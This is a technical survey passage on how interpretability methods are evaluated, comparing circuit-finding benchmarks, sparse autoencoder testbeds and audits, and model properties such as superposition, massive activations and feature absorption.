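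The replacement value probably explains much of the poor result for EAP with mean replacement. The CMD evaluations all use counterfactual values, which favours methods that also searched with those values. AUROC involves no replacement, so it doesn't favour them. On GPT-2, the two methods that used mean or optimal replacement have CMDs of 0.29 and 0.30, while the four that used counterfactual values have CMDs of 0.02 or 0.03. On the planted circuit, mean and optimal replacement did slightly better than counterfactual values for plain EAP.

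*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* shows how much this choice can matter. Geng and colleagues swapped some components of known circuits for others to make many circuits of equal size. They then counted the pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. For IOI, this happened in 6.1% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, 24.7% when they were averages and 19.5% when they were zeros. They always measured agreement using values from other prompts, so the test favours faithfulness scores that use the same kind of replacement. But even with matching replacements, the circuit with the higher score agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs among the circuits that four search methods found in pretrained models.

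The MIB team also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes more compute, which would make its scores noisier. But noise should pull AUROC towards chance (0.5), and 0.28 is well below that. Reversing the ranking would give a score of about 0.72, close to the gradient methods that are supposed to approximate exact patching. The cause may therefore be systematic. For instance, if replacing some true edges *increases* the preference for the right name, a list ordered from most helpful to most harmful would put those edges at the bottom. With a single small circuit, though, the low score could also be bad luck.

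A single planted model is a weak basis for ranking methods, because the order changes even between planted models. Plain EAP came last in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, but Tan and colleagues found that it had a higher average AUROC than either form of subnetwork probing. The ranking also depends on how AUROC is calculated. EAP-IG had the highest median when Tan and colleagues computed AUROC from ten circuit sizes, as MIB does, but ACDC had the highest median when they used all thresholds.

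The ranking of methods also varies across real models and tasks, so there is no single ranking for a testbed's ranking to match. On IOI in Llama, EAP-IG on activations ties for first. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, its CMD on the same model is 0.37, worse than the 0.18 for plain EAP with counterfactual values. Exact patching does well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen, and so does a method that Brunello and colleagues entered in the 2025 shared task. Their method scores whole paths through the network, and its CMD on IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen.

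MIB's table therefore doesn't establish whether the rankings differ because the planted circuit is a poor proxy for real models or because the scores, replacement values and tasks differ. Still, a researcher could not have predicted how the methods would rank on GPT-2 from this one planted model. A cleaner test would use many planted circuits, give each method the same number of examples, and calculate CMD on both the planted and real models.

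### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

MIB's second behavioural score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area *under* the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including its mistakes. The two scores differ when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example because it leaves out components that push the model towards the wrong one. If $f$ is 1.5, the excess over 1 improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD.

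At the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition based on MIB, three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask initialised with EAP-IG scores. On three combinations of model and task, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed edge scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. Their method had especially good CMD scores, although on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and concluded that the best method seemed to depend on the metric. None of the submissions they list has a score on the planted circuit, so the competition added no evidence on whether methods that do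 better on real models also recover known edges better.

The gap between the metrics widened in 2026. In September, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) reported first place on the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ordering of the edges by training on circuits of many sizes, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. The paper also notes that CPR has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one circuit size can offset poor faithfulness at another, and that CPR gives little weight to small circuits.

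A CPR of 5.6 means that faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, is more than five times that of the full model. For any one series of circuits, CMD must be at least CPR minus 1, so circuits with this average would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random. They may be good at producing the right answer, but they do not reproduce the strength of the model's preference. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared the released Matryoshka circuits with those of a new method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task, using whole components instead of edges. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the twelve combinations, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka.

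Tests on models with planted circuits might not have revealed this conflict. In Tan and colleagues' results, average CPR and average CMD add up to almost exactly 1 for every method, as they do when faithfulness never exceeds 1. Choosing by either metric would therefore lead to the same method on these models. Training with SIIT discourages components outside the circuit from influencing the answer, so leaving them out may remove little that works against the answer.

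### Finding variables inside activations

MIB's second track is about finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In this example, the researcher replaces the part of an activation that supposedly holds the position with the corresponding part from a prompt whose answer is in another position. The swap counts as a success if the model then chooses the option in the new position.

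Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns how to rotate the activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates has the expected effect. It is supervised, because its training examples show what each swap should do. The alternatives learn a mask that selects from existing coordinates, such as the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector (which MIB calls neurons) or the latents of an SAE.

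For answer position in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, DAS succeeded on 77% of swaps, ordinary dimensions on 63%, SAE latents on 51% and replacing the entire vector on 44%. On this average, ordinary dimensions did better than SAE latents in all twelve combinations of model and variable with scores for both, though sometimes by only a point or two. SAE latents were occasionally ahead at the best layer.

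For the carried digit in two-digit addition, DAS succeeded on 31% of swaps in Gemma, hardly more than the 29% for replacing the whole vector. Because this track has no planted model, the low score could mean either that DAS failed to find the variable or that Gemma doesn't compute a carried digit in the form the researchers assumed.

High scores have a similar problem. The only team to enter this track in the shared task added non-linear functions to DAS, and the success rate for finding the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1 8B rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. The simpler of the team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one, which makes it less likely that flexibility explains the gain but does not rule it out. Testing the method on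 a model known not to compute the variable would check this directly, but the track does not include such a model.

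## Sparse autoencoders ranked on synthetic features and on real activations

In February 2026, two groups trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on synthetic activations and ranked them by how well they recovered the known feature directions, but the two rankings differed. Tests on real language models don't settle the disagreement, because the scores researchers use in them have serious problems.

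### How the architectures differ

SAE architectures differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The average number active per input is called L0. The standard SAE uses ReLU and penalises large latents. Newer designs work differently:

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch. The average is still $k$, but some inputs can use more latents than others.
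- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes anything below it. Researchers can't set its L0 directly, so they have to search for a suitable penalty, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as costly.
- Matryoshka SAEs learn at several sizes at once. For example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation alone, and so must the first 512. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.
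- Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time. It takes the best match, subtracts it, and looks for the best match to what is left.

### Independent features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i), \quad c_i \sim \mathrm{LogNormal}(0,\ 0.25).$$

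Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. In one version, every feature is active with probability 0.625%. In the other, the probabilities have a long tail, ranging from about 6% down to about one in 316,000. Both versions have about 20 active features per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

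When the features had equal probabilities, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three architectures explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. When the probabilities had a long tail, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, at an explained variance of about 71%.

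The long tail explains part of this mismatch. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. Under the formula, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%, so TopK missed very little of the activity in a typical sample. But frequency can't explain the failures in the equal-probability version, where the three architectures must have reconstructed the activations from directions that mix features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for such solutions.

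### Features with a hierarchy

The second testbed is larger and has more structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}\big[g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)\big],$$

$$c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i), \qquad a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b.$$

Each feature gets a normally distributed random number $g_i$ and is active if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the feature is active with probability $p_i$. The correlations in $\Sigma$ make some features tend to be active together. The activation $a$ is the sum of the directions $d_i$ of the active features, weighted by their strengths $c_i$, plus a constant vector $b$.

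Most of the features, 10,880 of them, also belong to 128 trees. A "golden retriever" feature, for instance, would sit below "dog", which would sit below "animal". The generator enforces this with a further step,

$$c_{\text{child}} \leftarrow c_{\text{child}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_{\text{parent}} > 0],$$

so a child can be active only if its parent is. At most one child of the same parent is active at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. About 34 features are active per sample.

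Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They score the SAEs by mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also use the F1 score, which measures how well a latent's activity predicts its feature's activity, where 1 is perfect.

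Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other.

### Where the reversal comes from

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, so the two rankings conflict only over Matryoshka, which beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU on SynthSAEBench but had no clear advantage over them on the independent features.

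One possible cause is overlap between features. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula for random directions gives about 0.36 for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The 100-dimensional setting also has more active features per dimension. If all features are about equally strong, the other 19 active features in that setting disturb the reading of any one by roughly $\sqrt{19/100}$, or 44% of its strength, compared with $\sqrt{33/768}$, or 21%, in SynthSAEBench.

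The hierarchy could also favour Matryoshka. An ordinary SAE can activate fewer latents by building "dog" into its "golden retriever" latent and leaving the "dog" latent off for golden retrievers, a fault called absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has less to gain from this, because its early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later, more specific ones. The smallest nested SAE in the study also happens to have 128 latents, exactly the number of trees, and the features at the tops of the trees are the 128 most frequent ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies and strengths, and tried a deeper hierarchy. Matryoshka stayed ahead in nearly all of these tests, but none of them removed the hierarchy.

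However, the data can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. They scored each architecture by the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features.

| Architecture | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
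| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka came last at both settings, on the same benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best.

The remaining differences are in training and scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added their own loss term to Matryoshka to revive latents that had stopped responding. They report that this improved the results, especially at low L0. They also adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data. Their L0 values ranged from 15 to 45, which includes the true value of 34, while Korznikov and colleagues used 20 and 100.

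The SAE widths or the averaging probably differed too. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four nearly perpendicular directions, and its average cosine similarity with them could not be much above 0.5. TopK's 0.825 is impossible at that width if the average covers all true features, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used wider SAEs or averaged over something else. An SAE with enough latents is less likely to mix features. It isn't clear which of these choices moved Matryoshka from first place to last without a comparison that changes one at a time.

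### Five matches with real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to real models because it reproduces five known findings about SAEs trained on language models:

1. Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality tests despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on quality tests.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less well than ordinary supervised probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations. On SynthSAEBench, probes reached an average F1 of 0.974.
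4. Raising L0 makes latents miss fewer instances of their feature but give more false alarms.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

These matches show that all five patterns can arise when features are just directions with some hierarchy and overlap, so explaining the patterns doesn't require any more unusual property of language models.

The matches are weaker evidence that the benchmark can predict *new* results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew all five findings when they designed it, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated. Some of the matches would also be hard to avoid, because a probe trained on labelled examples should usually beat a latent trained without labels, and almost any detector trades misses against false alarms. The findings about Matryoshka and matching pursuit are more specific,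 but the Matryoshka finding disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues trained the SAEs their own way.

A better test would be to make a prediction and then check it on a language model. SynthSAEBench offers at least one candidate. When the strength of each feature varied widely, the old standard SAE had the best MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not expect and cannot explain.

Other researchers are already using the benchmark to develop methods, sometimes with different settings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes an experiment with 16,384 latents, one per feature, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used fewer latents than features.

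The real-model ranking that SynthSAEBench is supposed to match comes from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Its 252 SAEs cover seven architectures, three widths and six sparsity levels on two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the Matryoshka SAEs saw the same data in the same order as the others, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Matryoshka came first on five of eight measures at L0 values from 40 to 200, but often lost its lead above 200. Google has since used the design on larger models. Its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

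### Random baselines on Gemma and Llama

SAEBench's rankings depend on the quality of its tests, and Korznikov and colleagues doubted that the usual tests could distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping one part at or near its random starting values. An SAE's encoder decides which latents are active, and its decoder holds the directions that the SAE adds up. The "frozen decoder" and "frozen encoder" versions did not train the named part at all. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

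They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on several tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes what a latent responds to, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The best baseline scored 0.87, against 0.90 for full training. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single latent. The baseline scored 0.69, against 0.72 for full training. In the causal editing test, researchers change latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The baseline scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.72 for full training.

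Each pair uses the best baseline for that test, and no single baseline scored that well on every test. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
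| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across both models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing, though the gaps were often small.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that every latent pointed the wrong way. The interpretability and probing scores stayed the same, because those tests use only the encoder. Freezing the decoder therefore can't lower those scores directly, which helps to explain why SAEs with frozen decoders score only slightly below fully trained ones. When Chanin randomised the whole SAE and matched its L0 to the original, scores fell on all six tests in the audit, such as interpretability (from 0.79 to 0.69) and editing (from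 0.70 to 0.29).

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out close alignment, but a latent could still move substantially towards the feature, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have one of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a direction perpendicular to that starting point.

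The editing scores on Llama are hard to interpret for a different reason. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53. One baseline that explained none of the variance, and whose latents recognised concepts no better than chance, scored 0.485. The baselines may score close to the fully trained SAEs on this model because editing hardly works with any of the SAEs.

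The results still support the main complaint that a high score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found a model's features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights had interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK stay competitive on Gemma as well, and concluded that TopK's success on synthetic features was an artifact of the simple set-up. But if these tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the right features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma either.

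### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, covers six tests, two of which have particularly serious faults: spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender. In TPP, researchers switch off the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and check that the classifiers for other categories still work.

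TPP and SCR scores can both fall as an SAE trains. Chanin followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. When the test switched off 50 or more latents, TPP fell for all four. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of ten latents. Reconstruction, probing and interpretability all improved over the same period, though longer training could conceivably make SAEs worse in some way that only TPP and SCR detect.

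Most of the other tests also can't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those were basic statistics such as reconstruction error. The other three were an editing score and two versions of a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. On nine scores, a different variant came first with each seed. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.08 for these variants, compared with 0.44 for very different SAEs, such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

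Chanin adapted three tests to SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, to check whether the test scores track SAE quality at all. He then correlated the scores of 35 SAEs with the SAEs' MCC and F1.

| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
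| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing tracks MCC reasonably well, but with 16 latents almost every SAE is more than 99% accurate on single features, so good SAEs are hard to tell apart. At its standard setting, SCR looks acceptable when only trained SAEs are compared, but it ranked an artificial SAE with exactly the right directions and activity below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often features are active or how much their strength varies, though each of these checks used only five trained SAEs.

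This reasoning is partly circular. SynthSAEBench is used here to judge SAEBench, but the case for SynthSAEBench rests partly on its agreement with SAEBench. SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using, are also two of the five measures on which Matryoshka came first, so they contribute to the real-model ranking that SynthSAEBench reproduces. The evidence from Gemma doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to cast doubt on SCR and TPP. But the finding that probing tracks true quality depends entirely on how realistic the synthetic features are.

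### Partly known features inside GPT-2

A third option is to work out some of the features of a real model by other means. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Earlier research on the circuit suggested that three attributes of a prompt matter: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average:

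$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Anna}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Anna}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Adding the vectors for a prompt's three attributes to the overall average should approximately reconstruct the prompt's activation. To change the answer from Anna to Maria, a researcher subtracts Anna's vector and adds Maria's. Makelov and colleagues checked that such edits usually led to the same prediction as patching in the activation from a prompt that contained the other name. This let them use the vectors as a standard for judging SAEs.

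Each SAE could make the same kind of edit by removing one latent and adding another. Its latents did not have to match the supervised vectors, since an SAE might divide up the information differently and still be useful. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised vectors. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, did better, and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised vectors. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse. This agrees with the editing results for the fully frozen decoder on Gemma and suggests that training the decoder matters when a test uses it.

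The comparison favours SAEs in some respects. The successful ones were trained only on prompts for this task, and standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse. Makelov and colleagues also set TopK to three active latents because they already knew that three attributes were relevant, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar task. The vectors are ground truth only to the extent that the three attributes are the ones GPT-2 uses. They tried other sets of attributes and found none better, but every new task would need similar groundwork. They did not test BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka, so their results can't be used to choose between the two synthetic rankings.

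## Superposition, outlier activations and other properties that small testbeds may lack

Designers of synthetic benchmarks choose how much the features overlap and how strong each one is. In a language model, these result from training, which also produces properties that few testbeds have. Some of these become more pronounced as models grow. Others already appear in very small models trained on real text, so a testbed can lack them for reasons other than its size.

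### When it pays to share a dimension

The toy models of superposition suggest why a narrow testbed might have little of it. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, A and B. Each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present. The network can give the whole dimension to A. It then knows nothing about B and can do no better than guess B's average, $p$, for an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. Or it can store A as +1 and B as −1 and set negative readings to zero. This works perfectly unless A and B are both present. They then cancel, both readings are zero, and the squared error is 2. Sharing is better when

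$$2p^2 < p(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac13.$$

If errors on B matter only half as much as errors on A, the limit falls to ¼.

A network that imitates a short program may not need superposition, in which features share dimensions. It needs only a few variables, many of them used on every input, and even a small residual stream can have enough dimensions to represent each one separately. A language model, by contrast, has to represent a vast number of features that are each rarely relevant. Still, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results from toy models would generalise to real networks.

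In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described a clear case of interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its most direct path has one weight for each pair of current and next tokens, or about 16.8 million weights. But the model computes them all from two matrices with about a million entries each, so training can't set them independently, and some end up large only as a side effect of others.

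The largest of these weights from the token "IN", for example, favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Reading the model's knowledge from its largest weights would therefore be misleading. Ranking the weights by their effect on the model's output moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E", which completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in second place. This ranking doesn't fully solve the problem, because some weights with a considerable effect are harmful too.

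The model has 2.9 million parameters, only slightly more than the largest compiled models in TracrBench, so superposition doesn't require a large network. It depends on how much the network has to represent relative to its capacity, and researchers could reproduce that condition in a small testbed.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2. In that model, they occur in two fixed dimensions and only at the first token in the text and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, some exceed 15,000.

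Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. An MLP in one of the early layers multiplies two readings of its input together. For the affected dimensions, its output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. The few tokens whose vectors point along $s$ get an enormous output, and the affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together. The residual stream then carries the values along until one or more late layers add roughly the opposite amount and cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the second to last.

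These values can make a cosine similarity meaningless. Suppose one token has 2,622 and 1,547 in the two dimensions, and another has 802 and 477. The other 4,094 coordinates are all around 0.5 in size and have nothing in common between the two tokens, so they add about 32 to the length of each vector at right angles to the other. The similarity is

$$\frac{2622 \times 802 + 1547 \times 477}{\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2 + 32^2}\;\sqrt{802^2 + 477^2 + 32^2}} \approx 0.999.$$

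Without the two dimensions it would be 0. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem in GPT-2, where a few dimensions dominated several standard similarity measures.

Explained variance, a standard score for SAEs, has a related problem. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the first token in this example contributes a squared length of about 9.3 million, and all the others together contribute about 4.2 million if none has a massive activation. An SAE that reproduced only the first token could explain roughly 69% of the variance, unless the researcher excluded that token. The synthetic activations of Korznikov and colleagues have no such outliers, because their feature strengths almost always lie between ¼ and 4.

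The effect of ablating massive activations depends on what replaces them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at a single layer, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Zeroing the same number of typical values did no damage. But when they set the massive activations to their average values, accuracy stayed at 69%. A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that these few values are essential to almost every task, and one who used only averages would conclude that they don't matter. Both results make sense if the values are constants that the model relies on but that carry no information about the text.

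Massive activations, which are enormous at very few tokens, differ from outlier dimensions, which are fairly large at many. Dettmers and colleagues described outlier dimensions in 2022 in work on compressing models to 8-bit numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied that definition, which includes a threshold of 6, to LLaMA2-7B and found ten outlier dimensions, none of which was among the two with massive activations.

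Outlier dimensions are more clearly tied to scale. Dettmers and colleagues found that these dimensions spread to all layers at around 6.7 billion parameters, although the change looked gradual when the researchers ordered the models by how well each predicted text. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero, so if the largest value in a vector is an outlier of 60, each step is 0.47 and a value of 0.2 rounds to zero. Compression that worked well on a small model could therefore erase most of the detail in a larger one.

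### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In many language models, most of the attention then goes to the tokens with massive activations. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

Massive activations make these tokens convenient for this purpose. Before each attention step, models such as LLaMA2 rescale every token's vector to a standard length. In the example above, this roughly doubles the coordinates of an ordinary token, from 0.5 to 1. But the first token's vector is so long that rescaling shrinks its ordinary coordinates to about 0.01. Almost nothing of the word itself remains, so the heads attend to nearly the same vector in every text.

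On the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B concentrates its attention on "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention to such tokens adds nearly the same vector at every position, and that this vector changes little from one text to another. Treating the attention pattern as a map of where information flows could therefore wrongly suggest that "Summer" is important to the whole passage. In a Tracr model, by contrast, a head attends to the tokens that the program selected, so reading attention patterns directly works well.

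The newest models may not have massive activations or attention sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned term in each attention head, and the massive activations disappeared without hurting performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing the normalisation could remove massive activations while leaving the sinks in place, and that designers can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Explanations of massive activations don't always hold across models either. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single layer, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the basis of another 2026 explanation holds in only a few models.

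### Feature splitting and absorption

A synthetic dataset has a fixed list of features, so it has a correct level of detail for an SAE to learn, but a language model may not have one. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several more specific latents often replace one that responded to a general concept. This is called feature splitting. If three latents for different breeds replace a "dog" latent and cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the dogs in the data, the best single latent detects only half of them. On a benchmark that lists "dog" as one feature, this would count as a mistake, but the breeds may be equally genuine features of a real model.

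Larger networks can also split concepts. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes versions of an image classifier that range 300-fold in size. The smaller ones have a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds. A researcher who searched a large model for a neuron found in a small one might therefore find several neurons, none of which matched it exactly.

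Absorption, mentioned earlier as a possible reason for Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" and "the word *short*" as perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation on the word "short" is the sum of the two. An SAE can represent it with two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2, or with one latent that points halfway between them, at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty. The SAE therefore learns a latent for "short" that includes the first letter, and the "starts with s" latent doesn't activate on that word.

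Chanin and colleagues described this failure in 2024 in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S did not respond to "short". Testing the latent on "snake", "sugar" and "seven" would not have revealed the failure. SynthSAEBench can reproduce it because the benchmark's features form hierarchies, but the failure cannot arise in this form among the independent features that Korznikov and colleagues used.

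### Mechanisms that recur across model sizes

Findings from small models would transfer poorly if larger models solved the same problems in unrelated ways. For simple mechanisms, the evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token, which form half of the two-head circuit for repeated text. He measured these heads at 16 stages of training in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points.

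In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head of each model. The larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads attended more to the preceding token. The heads' positions in the network varied much more, so a finding such as "this head is in layer 3" might not hold even for a second copy of the same model. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they cause the model to do.

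In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues studied complete circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits for several tasks, including indirect object identification, tended to appear after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads sometimes replaced one another during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. But all Pythia models share the same training data and a similar design, so the study tests the effect of size but not of the other differences between them and frontier models.

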